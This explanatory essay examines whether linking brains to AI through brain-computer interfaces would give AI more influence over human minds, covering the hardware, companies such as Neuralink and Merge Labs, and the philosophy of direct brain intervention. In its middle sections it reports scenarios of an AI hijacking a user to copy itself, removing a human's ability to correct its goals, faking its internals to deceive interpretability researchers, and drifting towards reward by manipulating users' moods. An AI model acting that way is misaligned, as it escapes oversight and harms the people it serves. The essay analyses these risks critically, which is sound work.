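# Would linking brains to AI give AI more influence over human minds?

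## Brain interfaces and what coupling one to an AI would involve

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a brain to a computer to record brain activity, alter it, or both. Most BCIs are for patients. For example, a paralysed person can steer a cursor by trying to move a hand, or an implant can send current into the brain to ease a tremor. A coupled AI is an AI system that reads from a person's brain, writes to it, or both, through a lasting connection. Some technologists want to connect healthy brains to AI in this way, partly so that humans can keep up with machines that may surpass them. Critics respond that such a connection would let an AI shape perception, emotion and choice in ways that words cannot. Much of the dispute depends on what hardware can detect in a brain and what it can change there.

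### How neurons signal and how devices record them

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which signal by electricity and chemistry. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and a pulse of about a millisecond, called a spike, runs down the cell's output fibre. At the far end, the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A single spike carries very little information. An intention to move the hand to the left shows up only in the rates and timing of spikes across many neurons, so the field depends heavily on software that finds patterns. Decoding means estimating from recorded brain activity what a person perceives, intends or feels.

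The clearest signals come from electrodes inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because an electrode a tenth of a millimetre from a neuron can register its individual spikes. Implanting them requires surgery, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over time, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains. The electrodes also cover very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the coverage of 1,000 electrodes at 0.001% at most, though Aleph has a stake in the comparison because it is building a rival technology.

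Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by placing electrodes on the scalp. They record the summed voltage of very large groups of neurons, with millisecond timing but poor spatial resolution. Adding sensors does not fix this, because the blurring comes from how electric fields spread through the head. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the accompanying magnetic fields, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

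Other methods track blood oxygen instead of electrical activity. Active neurons draw extra blood, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps the resulting change in oxygen across the whole brain, in blocks a few millimetres wide. The blood response lags by seconds, and the scanner fills a room. Despite these limits, Jerry Tang and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct language that people were hearing or imagining, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing site. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which is portable, shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface.

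Functional ultrasound also measures blood, by bouncing sound waves off red blood cells. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives its spatial resolution as about 100 micrometres, far finer than fMRI. It produces a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but blood flow lags behind neural activity, which limits the effective time resolution to one or two seconds. Bone also interferes with the ultrasound, and the best results so far have come from people and animals with part of the skull removed or replaced. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. The image shows anatomy, and the next step, reading activity through bone at similar detail, is harder.

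### How devices change brain activity

Neural write-in means changing brain activity without going through the senses, using electricity, ultrasound, magnetism or light. Electricity is the oldest and most used method. Current from an electrode shifts the voltage of nearby neurons, making them fire or disrupting a rhythm they were locked into. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest, sends current through them continuously or when triggered. The current affects whatever is near the electrode, including nerve fibres that only pass through the area, so surgeons can choose where to stimulate but not which cells.

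Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head produces a brief, strong magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and induces a current in the tissue below. The pulse mostly affects the cortex, over an area a centimetre or more across. Focused ultrasound can reach deeper tissue. Several beams meet at one point, and the pressure there changes how readily neurons fire, though researchers still debate the mechanism.

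Light gives the finest control over neurons but requires the most change to the tissue. Neurons in the brain don't ordinarily respond to light, so in optogenetics, researchers give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive channel and then fire those cells with flashes. Most of this work is in animals. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a way to avoid altering the patient's own neurons. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the grafted cells' activity, and light would stimulate them. The patent does not establish that Neuralink has a working device.

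### Read-only, write-only and closed-loop coupling

In a read-only coupling, information leaves the brain and nothing goes back in through the device. Speech implants work this way, and the AI in them is a decoder. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system that Francis Willett and colleagues published in 2023. Electrodes record neural spikes from motor areas while a paralysed person tries to speak. For each short slice of time, a neural network turns the spike counts into probabilities for each speech sound. A language model then finds the most likely sentence. The system reached 62 words per minute with 23.8% of words wrong. Its output therefore depends on both the person's brain activity and the language model's estimates of what people tend to say. The weaker the brain signal, the more the output depends on the language model.

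A chatbot or an AI that carries out tasks can receive words from the decoder as it would receive typed ones. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the announcement of its stake in a BCI start-up, OpenAI foresees "AI operating systems" that would also interpret intent and adapt to the individual, working from limited and noisy signals.

Write-only coupling sends signals into the brain without recording from it. The main example is conventional DBS, in which a clinician sets the voltage, frequency and pulse width, and the device keeps to those settings whatever the brain is doing. Visual implants that turn a camera's picture into stimulation are also write-only. An AI in a write-only system would choose which contacts to use, how strongly to stimulate and in what pattern.

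A closed loop is a system that measures brain activity, acts on the person, measures again and adjusts. Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease already does this. One cycle goes as follows:

1. An electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to regulate movement, records the local voltage.
2. The implant filters out the part of the signal that oscillates 13 to 30 times a second, the beta band, and measures its strength. Strong beta activity tends to go with worse symptoms.
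3. A controller converts that strength into a stimulation setting. The rule may be a plain threshold. It may also be a learned one: *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes reinforcement learning, in which the program tries settings and comes to favour those that score well for this patient.
4. The stimulator delivers the pulses, and beta activity falls if they work.
5. The electrode records again, and the controller raises, lowers or keeps the setting.

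The patient does not have to do anything, or know that an adjustment has happened, for the loop to run.

A coupled AI of the sort that enthusiasts imagine would run the same cycle with different parts. A headset records while someone reads a report that an AI agent has written. A decoder estimates that the person found the second paragraph confusing, the agent rewrites it, and the headset records the person's reaction to the new version. This loop acts on the person through the eyes, so a device that only records can still be half of a closed loop. In a two-way version, the agent could choose a pattern of brain stimulation instead of a sentence, or use both. The hardware for that is immature, and Zhang places ultrasound systems that both record and modulate brain activity at the proof-of-concept stage.

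### What exists in late 2026, and what the companies are aiming for

Few people have an implant that reads commands from the brain. Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs a competitor, puts the number at around one hundred in a letter that Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, quotes. (DBS is far more common, but conventional DBS does not read anything.)

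Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, accounts for more than thirty of them. The first was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received the device in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the region that issues commands for movement. Software converts the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into commands for a computer. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that a maker uses to support its request to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward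 Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant itself is still investigational. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* reports that in a separate trial, the company's implant has produced speech in the voice a patient had before falling ill.

The company's aims reach well past this. Neuralink gives its mission as a "generalized brain interface" that would restore autonomy to patients now and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports the goal of a whole-brain interface. These aims can easily colour descriptions of the current product. Vance writes of Arbaugh having AI fused into his brain, but the first implant let him move a cursor by thinking, for messages, chess and video games. Products from Neuralink's rivals are also easy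 to overstate. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used an implant to talk with her grandchildren on the phone in real time, choosing her own words. That is a remarkable ability to restore, but the system only reads signals from the brain and does not send any to it.

Merge Labs has a research plan but no product. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. OpenAI describes the lab's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The company wants to reach many more neurons than electrodes can, without putting hardware into brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes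 a blog post in which the lab's staff propose to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by ultrasound. The founders told Core Memory that proteins inside the neurons would signal each cell's activity in a form that ultrasound can detect. The lab has not disclosed how the proteins would get there. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

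Conduit, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, wants to avoid surgery and gene therapy. *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026) describes its long-term goal as a wearable that carries commands from a person's thoughts to an AI assistant. So far it has built a data-collection operation in which volunteers sit in booths for two hours and converse with a language model, typing or speaking, while wearing a four-pound helmet that combines EEG, fNIRS and other sensors. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that the company gathered about 10,000 hours of data from thousands of people in six months. Its models learn to use brain activity from the seconds before someone types or speaks to predict text close in meaning to what the person then produces.

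In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026), who joined Conduit in July, reports steady progress on that measure. The match between predicted and actual meaning reportedly rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each doubling of the data brings about the same improvement but requires twice as much new data as the last. The post also forecasts a headband that sends half-formed thoughts to a coding agent in 2027, AI models that take in encoded brain activity directly and first efforts at writing to the brain by 2030, and an AI that feels like another limb by 2035. These are one employee's forecasts, and Bashkansky labels them optimistic. Conduit's current research is on reading from the brain.

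Others are also working on reading brain activity without implants. In June 2026, Meta presented the second version of Brain2Qwerty, which turns brain recordings taken from outside the head into text. That autumn, Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, began enrolling healthy volunteers for a first human study of ultrasound recording.

### Why some people want to merge with AI

Silicon Valley calls the hoped-for joining of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge". One motive is fear of being left behind. Altman argued in a 2017 essay, which Bashkansky quotes, that two species competing for dominance will come into conflict, and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Musk said in the same year that with a tight enough link the AI would not be "other" and would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the older, more emotional parts of the brain. By 2019 Musk was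 speaking of an "option of merging with AI", as R&D World recalls, and Neuralink has ever since presented its implants as a way to keep pace with AI.

Another, more everyday motive is that typing and talking are slow ways to tell a capable machine what one wants, and they lose some of the meaning. OpenAI bases its case for investing on this, arguing that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express intent. Blania argues that very capable AI will mean little to people unless some device lets them use it to imagine and understand more, and considers building that device as important as building human-level AI.

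Many people who support BCIs have no wish to merge with AI. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* limits its case to clinically supervised systems and sets enhancement aside. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs doubts that restoration and enhancement will stay separate. He told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and that the same technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones for people who want them.

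## The argument that a neural link would widen an AI's influence

A person who links their brain to an AI in order to keep up with it also gives the AI a new route into their mind. The worry about that route comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. A neural link can change mental states that words and images cannot change, or can change them more reliably.
2. An AI on the link could learn to use it towards an aim.
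3. The person could not reliably notice the influence or resist it.
4. The gain is large compared with what the AI can do through ordinary channels, such as text, speech and pictures.

If all four steps hold, the link would give the AI considerably more influence over that person. Critics seldom spell out every step, and they differ in which ones they rely on.

### What evidence bears on each premise

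*Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that conventional DBS for movement disorders can alter a patient's mood and thinking as a side effect. But to pursue an aim this way, an AI would have to produce a chosen mood in a particular person on most attempts. Premise 1 is stronger if stimulation reliably brings on a specific feeling, desire or choice, and weaker if the effects are crude or differ from one patient to the next. A lot also depends on whether stimulation can write a specific belief into a brain. If it can't, an AI could make someone anxious through the link but would still need words to tell them what to be anxious about.

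Premise 2 is already partly true, since adaptive DBS controllers can learn. But they target a single, easily measured signal, beta activity, and an AI trying to make someone more trusting would need a comparable signal for trust. The premise therefore depends on affective decoding, the decoding of emotional states from brain or body signals. If decoders can track emotions in everyday life, the AI can learn from their output. Otherwise, it has to measure its progress by what the person says and does, which an ordinary chatbot can already do.

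Premise 3 treats noticing an influence and resisting it as the same thing, but a person can notice an influence and still fail to resist it. Someone might know that the implant caused a surge of anger and still be angry, while someone else might never suspect the implant and blame a rude colleague. Experiments in which people sincerely defend choices they did not make would support the premise, and patients who can usually tell when their device has changed them would count against it. A spouse may also spot a change that the patient misses, and a device can log every pulse it delivers.

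Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. AI systems already change people's minds through conversation, so a link should be compared with a capable chatbot. A test would give the same AI the same aim twice, once with text alone and once with brain signals or stimulation added. If the link added little influence, the argument would fail even if its other premises were true.

### An AI with aims of its own

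The premises leave open whose "aim" is involved. In the most alarming version, it is the AI's. In the 2021 essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav asks whether BCIs would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Niplav assumes that an AI is a maximiser, a system that pushes its goal as far as it can, which is dangerous when that goal conflicts with human ones.

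niplav thinks that a neural link would weaken a common reassurance about such an AI, which is that it would be confined to computers and have no robots or factories to use. With write access to someone's nervous system, the AI would have a better chance of hijacking that person and using them to start more copies of itself, perhaps on more powerful computers or on machines connected to manufacturing. niplav calls this "direct neural takeover".

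Engineers could respond by limiting the AI to a few bits of information and a few brain regions. niplav replies that this would make the link less useful and might not make it safe, because what happens in one brain region affects others. The mood changes in DBS patients give this reply some support, since their surgeons were trying to affect movement.

niplav's other reason is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived among people who tried to manipulate them by talking, so humans have had a chance to evolve some defences against speech. They had no such practice with an adversary that sends signals straight into neurons. niplav, who disclaims any expertise in neuroscience, puts this forward tentatively.

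Biology may complicate the claim, because brains may have long faced hostile interference below the level of language. Some parasites change how their hosts behave, and the psychologist Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, suggests that this may have shaped the evolution of nervous systems. The proposed countermeasures include more complex signals and greater robustness, though the energy and computation they require limit how far they can go. The evolutionary account remains a hypothesis in an area the paper describes as virtually unexplored. Defences against a parasite's chemicals also may not stop current from an electrode. An AI in a closed loop could adjust within seconds, whereas parasites adapt over generations.

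Even if niplav is right about the missing defences, a brain that is easy to disrupt is not necessarily easy to steer. A strong enough current can cause a seizure in anyone, but getting a particular person to rent a server and copy a file onto it would take either detailed control of their intentions or some way of making them want to do it. The takeover argument depends on this finer control, which a lack of evolved defences does not provide.

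niplav also thinks that merging could give a misaligned AI a reason to act against its human partner. If the human can block the AI's actions or change its goals, a maximiser does better by removing the human, or at least the human's ability to interfere. On this view a merge helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser, so it can't be what makes the AI safe in the first place.

### An operator using the AI

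An AI that does exactly what its operator wants would not attempt a takeover, but it would be a better tool for an operator who wants to control people. Public discussion tends to blur these two risks. In 2017 the Morningside Group, 27 people including neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers, published a comment in *Nature* on the ethics of neurotechnology and AI. *Newsweek* summarised their concern as AI hijacking brain-computer interfaces and taking control of our minds. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that this was not exactly what the group had warned of. The group did foresee direct manipulation of the brain mechanisms behind emotions and decisions, but by corporations, hackers and governments.

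In the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Rafferty (2021) considers the extreme case of government control, permanent global totalitarianism. Rafferty calls BCIs an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. Permanent global totalitarianism would be such a catastrophe because it could destroy most of what humanity might have become, even if everyone survived. Rafferty exempts simple devices such as cochlear implants.

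Devices that record brain activity would expose dissenters who hide their views, including officials inside the regime. Brain stimulation could then punish a dissenting thought as it occurs, or suppress the anger that might have led to one. Rafferty imagines machine-learning programs that scan state databases of brain activity for hostile patterns and respond in real time. In this scenario, the AI enforces aims set by the state.

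Rafferty then considers the long-term effect on the world. At present, democracies sometimes collapse and dictatorships sometimes fall. If BCIs protected dictatorships from revolt and nuclear weapons protected them from invasion, democracies could still become dictatorships, but not the reverse. If a democracy has a yearly chance *p* of collapsing, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With an illustrative *p* of 0.5%, the chance is about 37% for 200 years and less than 1% for 1,000.

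But the result depends on dictatorships never failing. If each had a yearly chance *q* of becoming free again, the long-run share of dictatorships would settle at *p*/(*p* + *q*), which could be well below 100%. Rafferty gives some reasons to think *q* would not be zero: an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack could disable the implants. Rafferty thinks preventing the technology from spreading would be harder, because BCIs need no scarce material comparable to enriched uranium.

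This version of the argument depends less on premise 3 than niplav's does, because a citizen whose implant causes pain at the thought of protest may well know who is responsible. It depends more on premise 1, because the state must be able to recognise particular thoughts and suppress particular emotions in millions of different brains. Rafferty's claim that devices can already trigger and suppress emotions relies heavily on a 1969 book by José Delgado, a physiologist who experimented with electrical stimulation of the brain, so its strength depends on those experiments. The state must also get a device into everyone, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

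Companies would have more modest aims. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, consider a company that programs an AI adviser to nudge users towards whatever suits the company or its business partners. They also discuss hackers who use a two-way BCI to take control of the input to a user's brain. In that case, the user and the manufacturer may both believe the device is working as intended.

### A system that drifts towards its reward

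Influence can also arise without any human or AI intending it. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) examine brain foundation models, which are AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. They are concerned about models that act on what they decode. In a 2025 demonstration by the BCI company Synchron, a paralysed man controlled his smart home through an implant, and the AI turned his decoded intentions into complex actions without a separate command for every step. This is convenient because the AI fills in what the user leaves unsaid, but it also gives the AI some choice about how to fill it in.

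Training can shift that choice in ways nobody intended. Developers reward a system for doing well on something they can measure, such as speed or engagement, and the system may find ways to score well that do not serve the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm. Brain regions that plan movement become active before a person is aware of deciding to reach for a cup. A controller rewarded for speed could learn to start moving the arm on that early activity. It would do better on performance tests, but the person would lose the chance to decide against reaching. A system rewarded for engagement might similarly learn to shift its user's mood.

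The user may find this hard to detect. Someone who types a wrong letter sees it on the screen, but a BCI user cannot see how the model interpreted their brain activity, and the model may act within milliseconds on signals they were unaware of producing. This difference is smaller for some devices than the paper implies, since a person with a speech implant can read the sentence and see that a word is wrong. It is largest when the output is a change in how the person feels, because then there is nothing on a screen to compare with what they meant.

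Implanted stimulators raise a version of the same problem. A controller that keeps learning can drift from the behaviour that doctors validated, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that neither patient nor clinician could inspect the reasons for a given setting. The essay also says there are "no practical obstacles" to going from stabilising a depressed patient's mood to "nudging". That seems too strong, because raising someone's mood is a broad effect, and nudging them towards a particular product or vote would require the system to connect the change in mood to that target.

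Still, drift requires less capable technology than deliberate manipulation does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that current models cannot read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, which muscle movements easily disrupt. But a system can drift without understanding the person, as long as some of its adjustments score better than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to treat such systems somewhat like doctors or lawyers, with a duty of loyalty to the user.

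### Does the link add much to words?

One objection to the whole argument is that an AI clever enough to exploit a brain link could manipulate people by text instead. If it can work out which pattern of stimulation makes someone trusting, it can probably work out what to say to them. This is a serious problem for the takeover scenario, because the more capable the AI is, the less it needs the link. The objection is weaker against drift, since a simple stimulation controller that can't hold a conversation can still learn which settings raise its score. It also has little force against Rafferty's police state, because citizens can't ignore pain the way they can ignore propaganda.

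niplav makes a related point about the benefits of merging, which is that most proposals for it amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect its workings. A link that made the person twice as fast at this would be a real gain, but an AI that became twice as capable would cancel it. Put beside the takeover argument, this suggests a lopsided bargain: the human gets a quicker version of a channel they already had, while the AI may get a channel of a new kind. niplav came away from the exercise sceptical, but still thought research on BCIs about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before.

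In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Carl Shulman (2023) argues that direct links make little sense as a way of aligning advanced AI. He was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, an essay that urges humans to augment their minds before they lose control of AI. Shulman says that people who don't trust an advanced AI should not give it read-write access to their brains, and that an AI trying to help them will understand them very well through speech. He also argues that a wider channel would not change how fast humans think, which is the bottleneck. In his view, the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most.

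This advice is hard to fault, but it assumes that people know which AIs to trust. They might link to a system that seems trustworthy and isn't, or to one that was safe until a software update. Some people will also have reasons to accept a link that have nothing to do with alignment. For example, someone who cannot speak isn't helped by the point that speech is good enough.

### Links that only read

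niplav exempts read-only links from the takeover scenario, apart from the chance that the AI would learn about human psychology more quickly. Today's speech implants fit this exemption well. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that they intercept a command on its way to the muscles and leave private thought untouched. Even in Tang's fMRI work, which drew on brain areas beyond the motor cortex, participants could disrupt the decoding by deliberately thinking of something else.

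But a read-only link can still be half of a closed loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two consumer products, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor EEG in real time and respond with sound. An AI could use such readings to check whether its words were having the effect it wanted, and change them if not. The link would then improve ordinary persuasion or manipulation rather than replace it, and premise 4 is about the size of that improvement.

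niplav adds a case that needs no brain link at all. Researchers sometimes use software tools to inspect the inside of an AI model. A capable AI that knew those tools, and knew enough about the people using them, could change its own internals so that the tools displayed something designed to move them, such as signs that it was suffering from its confinement. Cutting off write access to neurons does nothing about this.

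Rafferty sees some promise in steering the market towards good wearable devices that mainly read brain activity, in the hope that satisfied customers would not want anything more invasive. Rafferty admits that this could backfire by showing people what the technology can do.

### Could a link help people spot manipulation?

The right interface could also make people harder to manipulate. A device might track someone's emotional reactions during a conversation and tell them about each one as it happened. They might then learn that a sales pitch was working on their fear of missing out, in time to discount it. Some people develop this awareness through meditation, but strong emotion can overwhelm it, and the emotion would not affect a device outside the brain in the same way.

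Erler and Müller describe proposals along these lines. In one, by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, an AI would monitor a person's physiology, mental states and surroundings, and warn them of possible biases in their decisions. Simpler versions would only tell someone that they were too tired to judge well, or that their attention had wandered. niplav suggests that a link could also let a human monitor the AI, following its reasoning in real time and catching it when it tried to hide something.

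If such devices worked, they would count directly against premise 3. They would only need to read brain activity, so they could protect people without stimulating their brains. But they depend on the same decoding of emotions that would help a manipulator. Readings that show a message is frightening the wearer could also show the sender that it is working. A monitor would therefore have to be independent of the AI it guards against and keep its readings from that AI. The wearer would also have to act on the warnings, and a person who knows that a message is playing on their fear may still be afraid.

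## Whether changing a brain directly is worse than persuading or manipulating

A good teacher has a lot of influence over a pupil's mind, and few people object. So even if a brain link gave an AI more influence, that alone wouldn't make it bad. Many critics assume that changing someone's mind by acting directly on the brain is worse than doing it by talking to the person. Philosophers have debated that assumption since at least 2007, mostly in discussions of drugs and brain stimulation, and several doubt it.

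### Five kinds of influence and how they overlap

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering considerations that the person can weigh and reject. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through a threat that makes one of them unacceptable. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Nudging, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized in 2008, means presenting a choice in a way that predictably steers people toward one option while leaving every option open. For example, a canteen might put the salad at eye level. A neurointervention changes mental states by physically altering brain states, for example with a drug or an electric current.

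The categories overlap because coercion concerns a person's options, persuasion and manipulation concern their reasoning, and neurointervention concerns the physical route by which they are influenced. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* (2018), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines an employer who makes staff wear scalp electrodes that boost their motivation. That is a neurointervention backed by coercion, and so is the pain that Rafferty's police state would send through an implant to punish dissent. A patient who asks for DBS receives a neurointervention that involves neither coercion nor manipulation.

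Nudging is harder to classify. Thaler and Sunstein deny that it is coercive because people can opt out, for example by ticking a box to leave a default savings plan. Critics call it manipulative because it gives people no reasons, as an article in The Philosophers' Magazine explains. *Neonatology in Austria*, on ethics in the care of newborns, treats a nudge as coercive to the extent that it bypasses deliberation. Other nudges are close to persuasion. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a messenger whom the audience will not immediately dismiss.

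### Levy's parity principle

In the 2007 book *Neuroethics*, Levy defended what is now called the parity principle. It holds that the means of changing a mind matter morally only through their effects on the person. *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?* (Ivanković, 2023) summarizes the principle as a rule to judge interventions by their costs and benefits, regardless of their nature.

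The case for parity starts from the fact that every change of mind is also a change in a brain. Talking therapy alters the brain, and so does a pill. If both relieve someone's anxiety by the same amount, last equally long and have the same side effects, it is hard to see what objection to the pill remains. Supporters of parity accept that real treatments differ in all these ways. They agree that a brain stimulator that makes some patients reckless is worse than a conversation that doesn't, but they deny that the use of an electric current is a further objection.

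The principle also means that someone who condemns an implant for making its owner shop compulsively must condemn a phone app that makes its user shop just as compulsively.

A lot then depends on what counts as a harm. If being unable to inspect or undo a change harms a person, a supporter of parity can share most of the worries about brain links. The remaining disagreement is about whether brain interventions cause that harm by their nature or just happen to cause it often.

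### Bublitz and Merkel on control

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the difference matters. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they distinguish indirect interventions, which a person perceives and then processes through psychological mechanisms, from direct ones, which reach the brain by some other route. Someone who hears a sales pitch can doubt it, remember the last one or walk away. An electric current affects the brain without engaging any of those capacities, so the person has less control over its effects.

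Bublitz later pointed out that "direct" is hard to define, in a comment on an article by the ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, published with their reply as Focquaert and Schermer (2015), *Moral Enhancement*. Suppose one person watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen and another swallows a pill that produces the same visions. The screen is causally more direct, because the brain responds as soon as light hits the retina, while the pill has to be digested and the drug has to cross from the blood into the brain. Bublitz therefore defines an indirect intervention as one that arrives through the outward senses, regardless of how long the causal chain is.

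Bublitz gives two reasons why people have more control over influence that comes through the senses than over direct changes to the brain. First, people have no conscious control over electricity, magnetic fields or chemical changes in their own heads. Second, evolution shaped the nervous system to handle sensory input, so even unconscious processing gives some protection against that input, but not against an electric current. The second reason is close to niplav's argument about evolved defences and is open to the same doubts. Bublitz admits that it rests on empirical assumptions and has exceptions, such as a heartbreaking story that moves listeners whether they like it or not.

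If control is what matters, though, a brain device can also give a person more of it. A patient who adjusts their own stimulator controls a part of their mental life that effort alone might not reach, and Bublitz sees no threat to autonomy there. The threat arises when someone else operates the device without the patient's consent. For an AI coupled to a brain, who sets the electrodes therefore matters more than the electrodes themselves.

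### Active and passive interventions

Focquaert and Schermer had proposed a different distinction, between active and passive interventions. An active intervention works through the person's own psychological or behavioural effort, while a passive one works by itself. Their example is a woman with poor impulse control who starts cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change habits of thought. The therapy takes weeks and depends on her taking part. If she decides that it is making her less spontaneous than she wants to be, she can stop, or keep some changes and reject others. Deep brain stimulation requires no such effort, and the change may come too abruptly or too subtly for the person to reflect on it. Drugs fall somewhere in between.

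Bublitz doubted that activity was the right thing to measure. A film about refugees fleeing across the sea may change a viewer's politics, even though viewers are a standard example of passive recipients. A person who takes LSD may spend hours examining their altered perceptions and asking what they mean. The passive method is also not always harder to undo, since a doctor can turn off a brain stimulator in minutes but nobody can undo a year of psychotherapy. Focquaert and Schermer replied that they would consider treating active participation as one part of control, but they still thought that deep brain stimulation was more likely to impair reflection.

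The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw made a different criticism. She thought the argument treated three separate questions as one: whether a change is sudden, whether the person can reject it at will, and whether they rationally endorse it. Her criticism and the answer to it appear in Schermer and Focquaert (2015), also titled *Moral Enhancement*.

Shaw argued that the suddenness of an influence and a person's ability to reject it are poor guides to whether it is acceptable. A weekly injection could strengthen someone's empathy gradually, leaving plenty of time to stop. A reckless driver might reform immediately after hearing a crash victim speak, and nobody would worry about the driver's autonomy. People also cannot always reject the conclusion of a good argument. Someone may badly want to believe that a profitable plan is also honest, and find after a frank conversation that they no longer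 can. Being unable to back out can even help. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive, and an instant cure for addiction might serve an addict better than a slow one they could abandon.

Shaw's own test is rational endorsement, which asks whether an intervention changes people by giving them good reasons to change. Moral argument passes because it works only if it convinces the listener. Brain stimulation fails, and so do several methods that don't act directly on the brain, including subliminal messages, hypnosis and falsely telling someone that a sugar pill strengthens willpower. Shaw adds that a change can fail this test without making a person less autonomous, as when a natural shift in hormone levels makes someone more cautious. But anyone who secretly altered a person's hormones to steer them would be failing to respect that person.

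Schermer and Focquaert accepted most of this. They said they had claimed only that direct interventions are more likely to be passive, not that all of them are. They put subliminal messages at the fully passive end of their scale, with hypnosis close to it. In discussing Ulysses, they distinguished two senses of autonomy: the right to make one's own choices, whatever the reasons behind them, and the ability to live by one's own values. A forced cure might improve the ability while still violating the right. They also pointed out a limit to Shaw's test. A person can decide on good moral grounds to become more empathetic, but argument alone may not be enough to change them. If they choose a drug or a device to complete the change, and endorse the result, Schermer and Focquaert find that acceptable.

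### Douglas's puzzle

Douglas's 2018 chapter challenges all these accounts with two imaginary prisons. In the first, the superintendent responds to a run of attacks by releasing a visible, odorless spray into the corridors. The spray reduces extreme aggressive impulses by acting on one region of the brain. In the second, the superintendent paints the corridors green, and seeing the walls has the same calming effect. Both superintendents announce their plans in advance. Neither method carries health risks or has other significant effects on the mind, and violence falls in both prisons. Douglas expects most people to object to the spray, but considers the paint harmless.

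Douglas adds a third prison to test whether the calming spray seems worse than the paint only because it enters the prisoners' bodies. The superintendent there sprays an antiviral drug that makes infected prisoners less contagious without helping them recover. This drug invades the body just as much as the calming spray does, but it seems less objectionable. So at least part of what is wrong with the calming spray has to do with the mind, even though the paint has the same effect on the mind.

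Douglas considers several ways to distinguish changing a brain directly from influencing it by other means. One, from Merkel, is that a prison superintendent is entitled to choose the colour of the walls but not the chemistry of anyone's brain. If the brain is off limits because it is part of the prisoner's body, this is the bodily objection again. If it is off limits because of the kind of mental change involved, someone still has to explain what is wrong with that kind of change, and that explanation would make the point about entitlement unnecessary.

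Another suggestion, close to Shaw's view, is that the spray bypasses reason. But the green paint doesn't give the prisoners a reason to be calm. Douglas assumes that seeing it sets off a subconscious process they neither direct nor understand, so the paint bypasses reason too.

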